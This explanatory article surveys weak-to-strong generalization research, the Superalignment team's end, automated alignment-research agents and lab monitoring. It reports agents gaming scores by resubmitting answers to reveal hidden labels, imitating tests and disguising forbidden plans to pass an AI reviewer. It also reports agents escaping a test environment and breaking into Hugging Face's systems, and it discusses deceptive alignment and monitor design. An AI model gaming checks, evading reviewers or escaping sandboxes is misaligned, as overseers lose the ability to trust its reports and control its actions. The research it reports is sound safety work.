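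Suppose a manager who speaks little French marks a bilingual assistant's translations, often wrongly. The assistant may realize that the manager wants accurate translations and produce those, or may learn to produce whatever the manager tends to approve, mistakes included. The team hoped that a strong model would likewise work out what its supervisor wanted instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. A strong model should already have most of the skills it needs from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, so the supervisor only has to show it which skill to use.

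### A small model in the human's place

Nobody had a superhuman model to test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small language model to represent the human supervisor and a large one to represent the superhuman system. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For most tasks, the experiment had four steps:

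1. The researchers train the small model, called the supervisor, on half of the examples, using the correct answers.
2. The supervisor labels the other half, making some mistakes.
3. The researchers train the large model, called the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

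The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the PGR is 50 percent, because the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

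A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 80 percent means the student is right 84 percent of the time, so it makes 16 mistakes in 100 answers, compared with 10 for the ceiling model. Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers, so developers could not use it on tasks that nobody can judge.

### Language, chess and reward models

The team tried three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense into yes-or-no questions. In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

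| Task | PGR from ordinary training on the supervisor's labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss, described below |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the text of the conversations |

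Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, even though training had rewarded them only for matching the supervisor's labels. But the method did worst on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

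In chess, larger students also recovered a smaller share of the gap when the supervisor stayed the same. Some students with very weak supervisors even played worse than the same model did without any puzzle training.

In chess, the strongest model did better when the weakest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one, and so on, than when the weakest supervised the strongest directly. This resembles the chain of systems in the Superalignment plan, but the experiment measured only whether the models found good moves, not whether they were trustworthy. In preliminary tests, the same technique helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

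For reward modeling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They suspected this step made the relevant ideas easier to bring out with a small amount of training.

### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

A student trained long enough on a supervisor's labels may start to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap in ability between the two was large, students often improved and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have helped, but finding that point required the correct answers.

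The team's most successful remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, an addition to the training objective that rewards the student for standing by its own answers. Ordinary training moves the student towards the probability that the supervisor gives. The confidence loss moves it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

The student's answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α is its weight in the training target. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 40 percent chance of being true and the student gives it 80 percent. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 40 percent. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 85 percent, so training moves the student's estimate slightly further from the supervisor's. The researchers used 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α gradually from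 zero during the first fifth of training, when the student mostly follows the supervisor's labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The loss also made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes.

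The confidence loss reinforces the student's answer whether or not it is right, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its weak supervisor. It slightly reduced performance for smaller students and did not help on every dataset. The method also relied on the researchers having balanced the datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer. In each batch of questions, it counted as "yes" the half to which the student gave the highest probabilities. This balancing is impractical for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing.

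### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues named two important differences between their experiment and supervising superhuman systems, and expected both to make their results look too optimistic. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than the student models imitated a small model's mistakes, and the students' pretraining data already contained human-level answers.

Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. That is encouraging, but it may be because they had learned little in pretraining about how small models go wrong. They had learned a great deal about people, so a superhuman model trained on human writing could perhaps easily predict what a human supervisor would say and become the "human simulator" that Christiano and colleagues described in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge".

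To see how much this could matter, the researchers added a sentence stating the supervisor's label to the end of every question, so the student could match the labels just by repeating them. On the language tasks, the average PGR fell from around 20 percent in the original experiment to 0.2 percent with ordinary training, and from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the main result depends on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

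The results could also be too pessimistic if people's mistakes are less regular than a small model's. Suppose a teacher marks addition problems and gets a random 20 percent wrong. Correct addition still fits the marks best, so a good student will learn to add. But if the teacher always forgets to carry, addition without carrying fits best. In one test, the researchers replaced a supervisor's predictable mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became far more accurate than its labels.

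"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warned that random mistakes are not a realistic model of human supervision. People make careless mistakes, but many of their errors follow patterns, such as the preference for agreeable answers that makes chatbots flatter their users. It therefore seems more likely that future models will learn such patterns than that human mistakes will average out.

### Answers the model has already read

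The other difference is that the student models' pretraining data probably included many of the answers. The science questions, for example, resemble questions that people discuss online. The weak supervisor may only have elicited human-level answers from that data. A superhuman model would need to give answers that no person has written down, which may be harder to elicit.

This could also make the measured PGR too low. Having seen the answers raises the ceiling as well as the student's score, so the student has a larger gap to close. Overall, though, it is more likely to make the PGR too high, because the student needs to learn less from the weak labels when the answers are already familiar.

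An experiment with images avoided most of this problem. AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet correctly named the main object in 56.6 percent of pictures. The stronger of two students reached 64.2 percent, and its ceiling was 74.9 percent, so it recovered about 42 percent of the gap. Weak supervision can therefore bring out abilities that a model did not learn from labelled examples, although recognizing the objects in these pictures is a task people can already do well.

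### Supervising what people can judge

This approach leaves the supervisor weak, but developers can combine it with assisted oversight. Leike, who took part in the research, proposed several ways to do this in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. His basic idea was to use assisted oversight wherever people can judge the work with help, and to rely on generalization for the rest, such as tasks that are no easier to judge than to do.

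For recursive reward modeling, this would mean that people compare answers with the help of AI assistants. Developers would then use these comparisons and the best weak-to-strong techniques to turn their most powerful model into a reward model. In debate, people would judge some debates, and the powerful model would learn to judge new ones. For a decomposed task, people would supervise only the smallest pieces. In all three, assisted oversight improves the labels, and generalization extends them to cases nobody has labelled.

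The combination works only if what models learn from tasks that people can judge carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess by training models only on easy puzzles and their correct answers. The models improved overall, including on some puzzles harder than their training examples. But on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. A rougher test on language tasks, in which GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, gave much better results, though those rankings may have been unreliable.

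Ansh suggested in the LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that developers might avoid the jump in difficulty. Some subjects, perhaps including the design of secure cryptography, may be as hard as alignment research but much easier to judge. People could supervise AI systems well in those subjects and hope that the good behaviour carries over to alignment research. Ansh thought this would probably be easier than generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones, but had no experiment to support it.

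The post also gave a practical reason why few researchers had tested the two approaches together. Assisted oversight needs a supervisor that can follow instructions, which a model at GPT-2's level cannot do. A more capable supervisor would have been much closer in ability to the model it supervised, which would have left less generalization to test.

### How far it has to reach

Leike used orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of pretraining computation to estimate how much improvement the Superalignment plan needed. An automated alignment researcher might be up to four orders of magnitude beyond human level, and superintelligence more than ten. The experiments had covered about seven, but had not recovered the whole performance gap.

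He suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and that people's ability to judge better answers than they can produce might cover at least one or two more. Assisted oversight or other techniques would then have to cover the last one or two. As support, he said that in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the difference between the answers hired workers could write and those they could judge had been worth two to three orders of magnitude. He called the figure of four a rough guess. It also assumes that the gains from different techniques add up, which nobody had tested.

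He gave another example of the evaluation assumption from his own experience. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but once Burns suggested it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. However, it is easier to see that an idea is worth testing than to know that a finished method is safe to use on a superhuman system.

### A leap of faith

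When developers apply the method to a task that nobody can judge, they cannot check whether it has worked. Leike called this "a leap of faith on generalization" and said he did not like it. A superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking this leap, and that would be a natural moment for it to act against them.

He therefore also wanted to use the method for validation, as one of many checks on whether a model's claims are consistent. Only an honest model or one that lies consistently could pass them all. Each new check would make consistent lying harder, so developers would want enough checks that even their best models couldn't do it.

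The experiments did not include a model that was trying to deceive its supervisor. Burns and colleagues listed the assumptions they made for using the method in an alignment plan, and one of the assumptions was that pretrained models will be very capable but will not have long-term goals or be deceptively aligned. They did not claim this was true and said researchers should test it.

Ansh doubted that anyone could gain much confidence in weak-to-strong techniques if models were deliberately uncooperative. In a demanding test, one team would train models to undermine a technique, and another would have to show that it still worked. A commenter on the post predicted that no weak-to-strong technique would pass, but that some forms of assisted oversight would. A human supervisor with good assistants can at least look for sabotage, whereas a method that relies on the student's own judgement offers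 little protection if the student uses that judgement to mislead.

### Repeating the experiment

Burns, Leike and colleagues announced the research in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which offered free code and $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman AI. Other groups then tried the method on models that anyone can download.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to supervise one with 8 billion. The group tried 25 language datasets and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. On all of the other 21, the larger model, the student, beat its supervisor. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was small enough to be chance. This is consistent with the original result, because at OpenAI the confidence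 loss had also done little for models of this size.

Most of EleutherAI's other ideas failed. Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's improved labels did not consistently help, and neither did removing examples where the supervisor's label looked suspicious. The group suggested that ordinary training might already bring out nearly everything the model knew about these tasks. It also pointed out that results varied so much between tasks that developers would need a more reliable signal than unaided human judgement to tell whether the method had worked.

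Human researchers continued to make slow progress. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent with small open models. This result became the baseline for AI agents, which later scored much higher.

### Training without a supervisor

If a strong model already has the knowledge, it might not need a supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Burns and Leike, by then at Anthropic, were part of the team.

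Their method starts with a few random labels and gradually adds and corrects others. It looks for a set in which the model can predict each label from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be labeled correct. Labels that follow correct arithmetic fit together well, so the search tends to find them.

The researchers also compared the method with labels from real people, whereas the 2023 experiments had mostly used labels from a small model. One task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60 percent of the time, while the model was right 80 percent of the time, as often as when it was trained on the correct answers. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, it scored about as well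 as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another AI model gave those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy on the blog posts.

The method fails when nothing points the model to the criterion people care about. Wen and colleagues tested it with an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Because the model was asked only which poem was better and wasn't told about this preference, it did no better than chance. Some supervision is therefore still needed to specify what people want, especially when it is unusual.

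### When something stands out more than the truth

The opposite failure is more worrying for oversight. A model may find a clear, perfectly consistent pattern in the data that has nothing to do with the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argued that standard datasets hide this problem. The paper tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from correct answers to easy questions.

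In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, but the text said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and many methods sorted them by political leaning instead. People who could not check the answers themselves might not notice if the model had learned to follow the character's opinion or the political leaning rather than the truth.

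Real data may also be unbalanced. A developer looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples, so Canavan and colleagues tried training sets in which 99 or 100 percent of the commands were safe. They also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether methods would produce lower confidence scores for the opinions. No method did reliably well on these challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding correct answers to easy questions, helped only partly.

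These tests did not use the original confidence loss, but they give reason to be cautious about it, because it also strengthens whatever answer the student already tends to give. It assumes that the researchers know how many answers should be "yes".

### What the theory assumes

Researchers have tried to explain mathematically when a student should beat its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. For problems with numerical answers, it also proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 on some scale and their answers differ by 3,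 the student's error is at most 7.

That would be useful because developers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But a student can also disagree with a supervisor who is right, so the guarantee depends on its assumptions.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how a larger network can learn from a smaller one that specializes in a single task. Its proof assumes that the larger network already has knowledge of the task from pretraining. This assumption is plausible for familiar language tasks, but developers would need to find out whether it holds for judging the safety of a superhuman plan.

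Some of the student's improvement may also come from the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that a weak model may know things that a strong one does not, and proposes a way to separate the supervisor's contribution from the strong model's own knowledge. If the student correctly answers a question that its supervisor gets wrong, and so does another copy of the strong model trained on correct answers, the success probably comes from the strong model's own knowledge. The distinction matters because a supervisor much weaker than the student may have little knowledge left to add.

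### What weak-to-strong generalization changed

Weak-to-strong generalization relaxes the judge assumption, because the supervisor can often be wrong as long as the labels still show what people want and the mistakes are not too easy to learn. The method does not need the decomposition, evaluation or honesty assumptions unless developers combine it with assisted oversight. If they use a chain of models, it still needs the preservation assumption.

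In exchange, the approach depends far more on the training assumption, and needs a more demanding version of it. The training signal is now flawed, yet the model has to do what the supervisor meant, including on tasks where nobody can check.

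## The end of the Superalignment team and the automated researcher in practice, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years, but the team lasted just over ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and on 17 May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's wider research (cited in Goldman, 2024).

Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). OODA Loop quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". Sutskever had already seemed to disappear from view after Sam Altman, whom the board removed in November 2023, returned as chief executive.

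### The missing computing power

Four days after the news of the team's end, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received its promised share, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of their account, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for the specialized chips that AI research needs, and the team's budget never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

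One source also said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. The difference is large because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. Suppose it had 100 units then and 300 a year later. Five units a year would add up to the promised 20 over four years, but would be less than 2 percent of the company's total by the second year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That would be a small fraction of the promise if OpenAI meant 20 percent a year, but possibly close to it if OpenAI meant 5 percent of its July 2023 computing power a year.

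Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's own figures. But the sources agree that the team had to ask for computing power and was often refused, so the promise did not give it a predictable budget.

### Where the people and the plan went

Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever cofounded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. By late August 2024, Fortune's list of people who had left OpenAI also included John Schulman, Jeffrey Wu and Collin Burns, who had led the work on weak-to-strong generalization. All three people who wrote OpenAI's alignment plan of August 2022 (Leike, Schulman and Wu) had now left the company.

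Researchers at Anthropic continued to pursue the idea of an automated alignment researcher. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduces particular safety failures in language models, such as flattery and political bias, with little human help. A month later, a team that included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former OpenAI researcher, published a more ambitious test.

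### Agents that study weak supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a model with half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings and code. They worked about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000. Their best method recovered 97 percent of the performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they had far more working hours and could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times.

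Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the larger model first on the half of the examples whose labels the smaller model was most confident about, and then on all of them. This recovered 68 percent of the gap. Wen and colleagues said that understanding and verifying such ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have, which supports the evaluation assumption for now. They expected that agents optimizing only for results would eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

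The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted and that were unrelated to learning from a weak supervisor.

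| What the agents did | Why it raised the score |
|---|---|
| Picked the most common answer to each mathematics problem | The most common answer was often correct |
| Grouped programs by the model that had written them | Some models wrote correct programs more often |
| Ran the programs on tests | This showed which were correct without using either model's judgement |
| Trained repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the best result | Some runs score higher by luck |
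| Changed one answer, left the rest alone and submitted again | A rise or fall in the score revealed the correct answer |

The researchers tried to close these loopholes, but the agents found others. Even with a precise score and hidden answers, people had to work out whether a high score meant the method was good.

### Ten failures that a test can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to everyday alignment work. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

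For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

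Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five public tests using a geometric mean, which a low result on any one test reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, a method that closes 90 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 60 percent. They did not count methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

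The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them did well in conversations generated by Petri, an automated auditing tool, to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave, not just their scores on a few tests.

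### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each written about at least one of the failures. These people had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, in an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for people. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

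However, the people submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Under the geometric mean, an idea can score zero by failing a single test, a fault an agent could see and correct on its next attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat the results as a direct comparison. They took them as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods.

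Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had first read the same human research, so this result does not mean that human ideas are useless to the agents.

An AI model checked the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Some agents wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warned that their agents had not tried hard to avoid detection and that other agents might.

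### Training a slightly stronger successor

The same study included an early version of a step the Superalignment plan depended on. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by a common measure. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

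The unfinished model had already received some training on how to behave, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same audit that produced the final score. The result covers only these ten failures, and Chen and colleagues said it does not directly apply to alignment as a whole. It shows that a model can do useful work on a stronger successor when people have already decided what to measure. It does not test the preservation assumption, because nobody checked whether the successor could be trusted to train the next model.

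Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them existed. They gave AI-assisted oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as examples of alignment research that is much harder to score. New or rare failures have no test, and some may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI continued to pursue automated research after the Superalignment team ended, but with a broader goal. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving superintelligence alignment. The 2023 plan gave alignment research priority, whereas OpenAI now says that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher.

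OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time.

The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurements. An AI agent decided whether tasks had succeeded, and the success rates cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine, so they leave out work whose quality is a matter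 of judgement.

### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested that kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments, to write its own paper on each question. Some of the scientists behind the original papers then reviewed the results.

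The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the scientists' own early ideas. But they dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other was supposed to find a way to detect when a model is working with data unlike its training data. It gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

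The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the scientists found. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

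Kirgis and colleagues pointed out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well as the AI reviewers. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers are already better at judging research than agents are at doing it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Some members of the core team were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so a fault in the software around the first model is a less likely explanation. The result shows what agents could do in mid-2026, but it is little evidence of how long the weakness will last. Kirgis and colleagues planned more tests with newer models.

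The studies' findings are more consistent than their headlines. Agents did well when they could use a score after each attempt to see whether they were improving, and poorly when they had to judge for themselves whether a result was important or a failed idea was worth retrying. Developers could train agents on people's judgements of such research, but this brings back a problem seen in 2017, when a robot hand trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping an object.

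### When many studies share one mistake

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine how this problem affects a laboratory's decision about whether its next model is safe. They argue that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, proposed debate in 2018.

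Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. In others, people's judgement is systematically wrong, and training on that judgement concentrates an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

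Even if each study is sound, the conclusion drawn from them together can be wrong. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and each would miss such a model 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss such a model, that chance rises to at least 10 percent. These figures are only illustrative. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be common because the agents doing the research would have the same weights and training data.

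They doubt that debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling can solve this in their present form. Splitting up a safety assessment leaves some questions on which experts still disagree, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. Decomposition would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

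One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much of the original research the new studies had kept.

### What the laboratories rely on now

The three laboratories now describe combinations of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists isolated research environments, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections against misuse and misalignment after release. Anthropic's studies of automated research rely on automated audits and on AI monitors that read agents' code and written reasoning. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan proposes AI-assisted oversight, which it calls "amplified oversight", to help produce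 an aligned model. It adds monitoring and access controls to limit harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

Monitoring became more urgent for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system OpenAI has built since then. Probes detect warning signs in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can go through the full record before alerting a person. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The system's designers already knew about that case, so a real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training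 reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

This kind of monitoring can catch an agent that breaks out of its environment, but people can't use it to check whether the agent's research is right. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to automate AI research fully while keeping the systems aligned. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend the company announced its research intern.

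OpenAI has also begun letting outsiders check its safeguards, as Leike had wanted in 2023. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

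Apollo's part of the work is the most directly relevant to monitoring. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.
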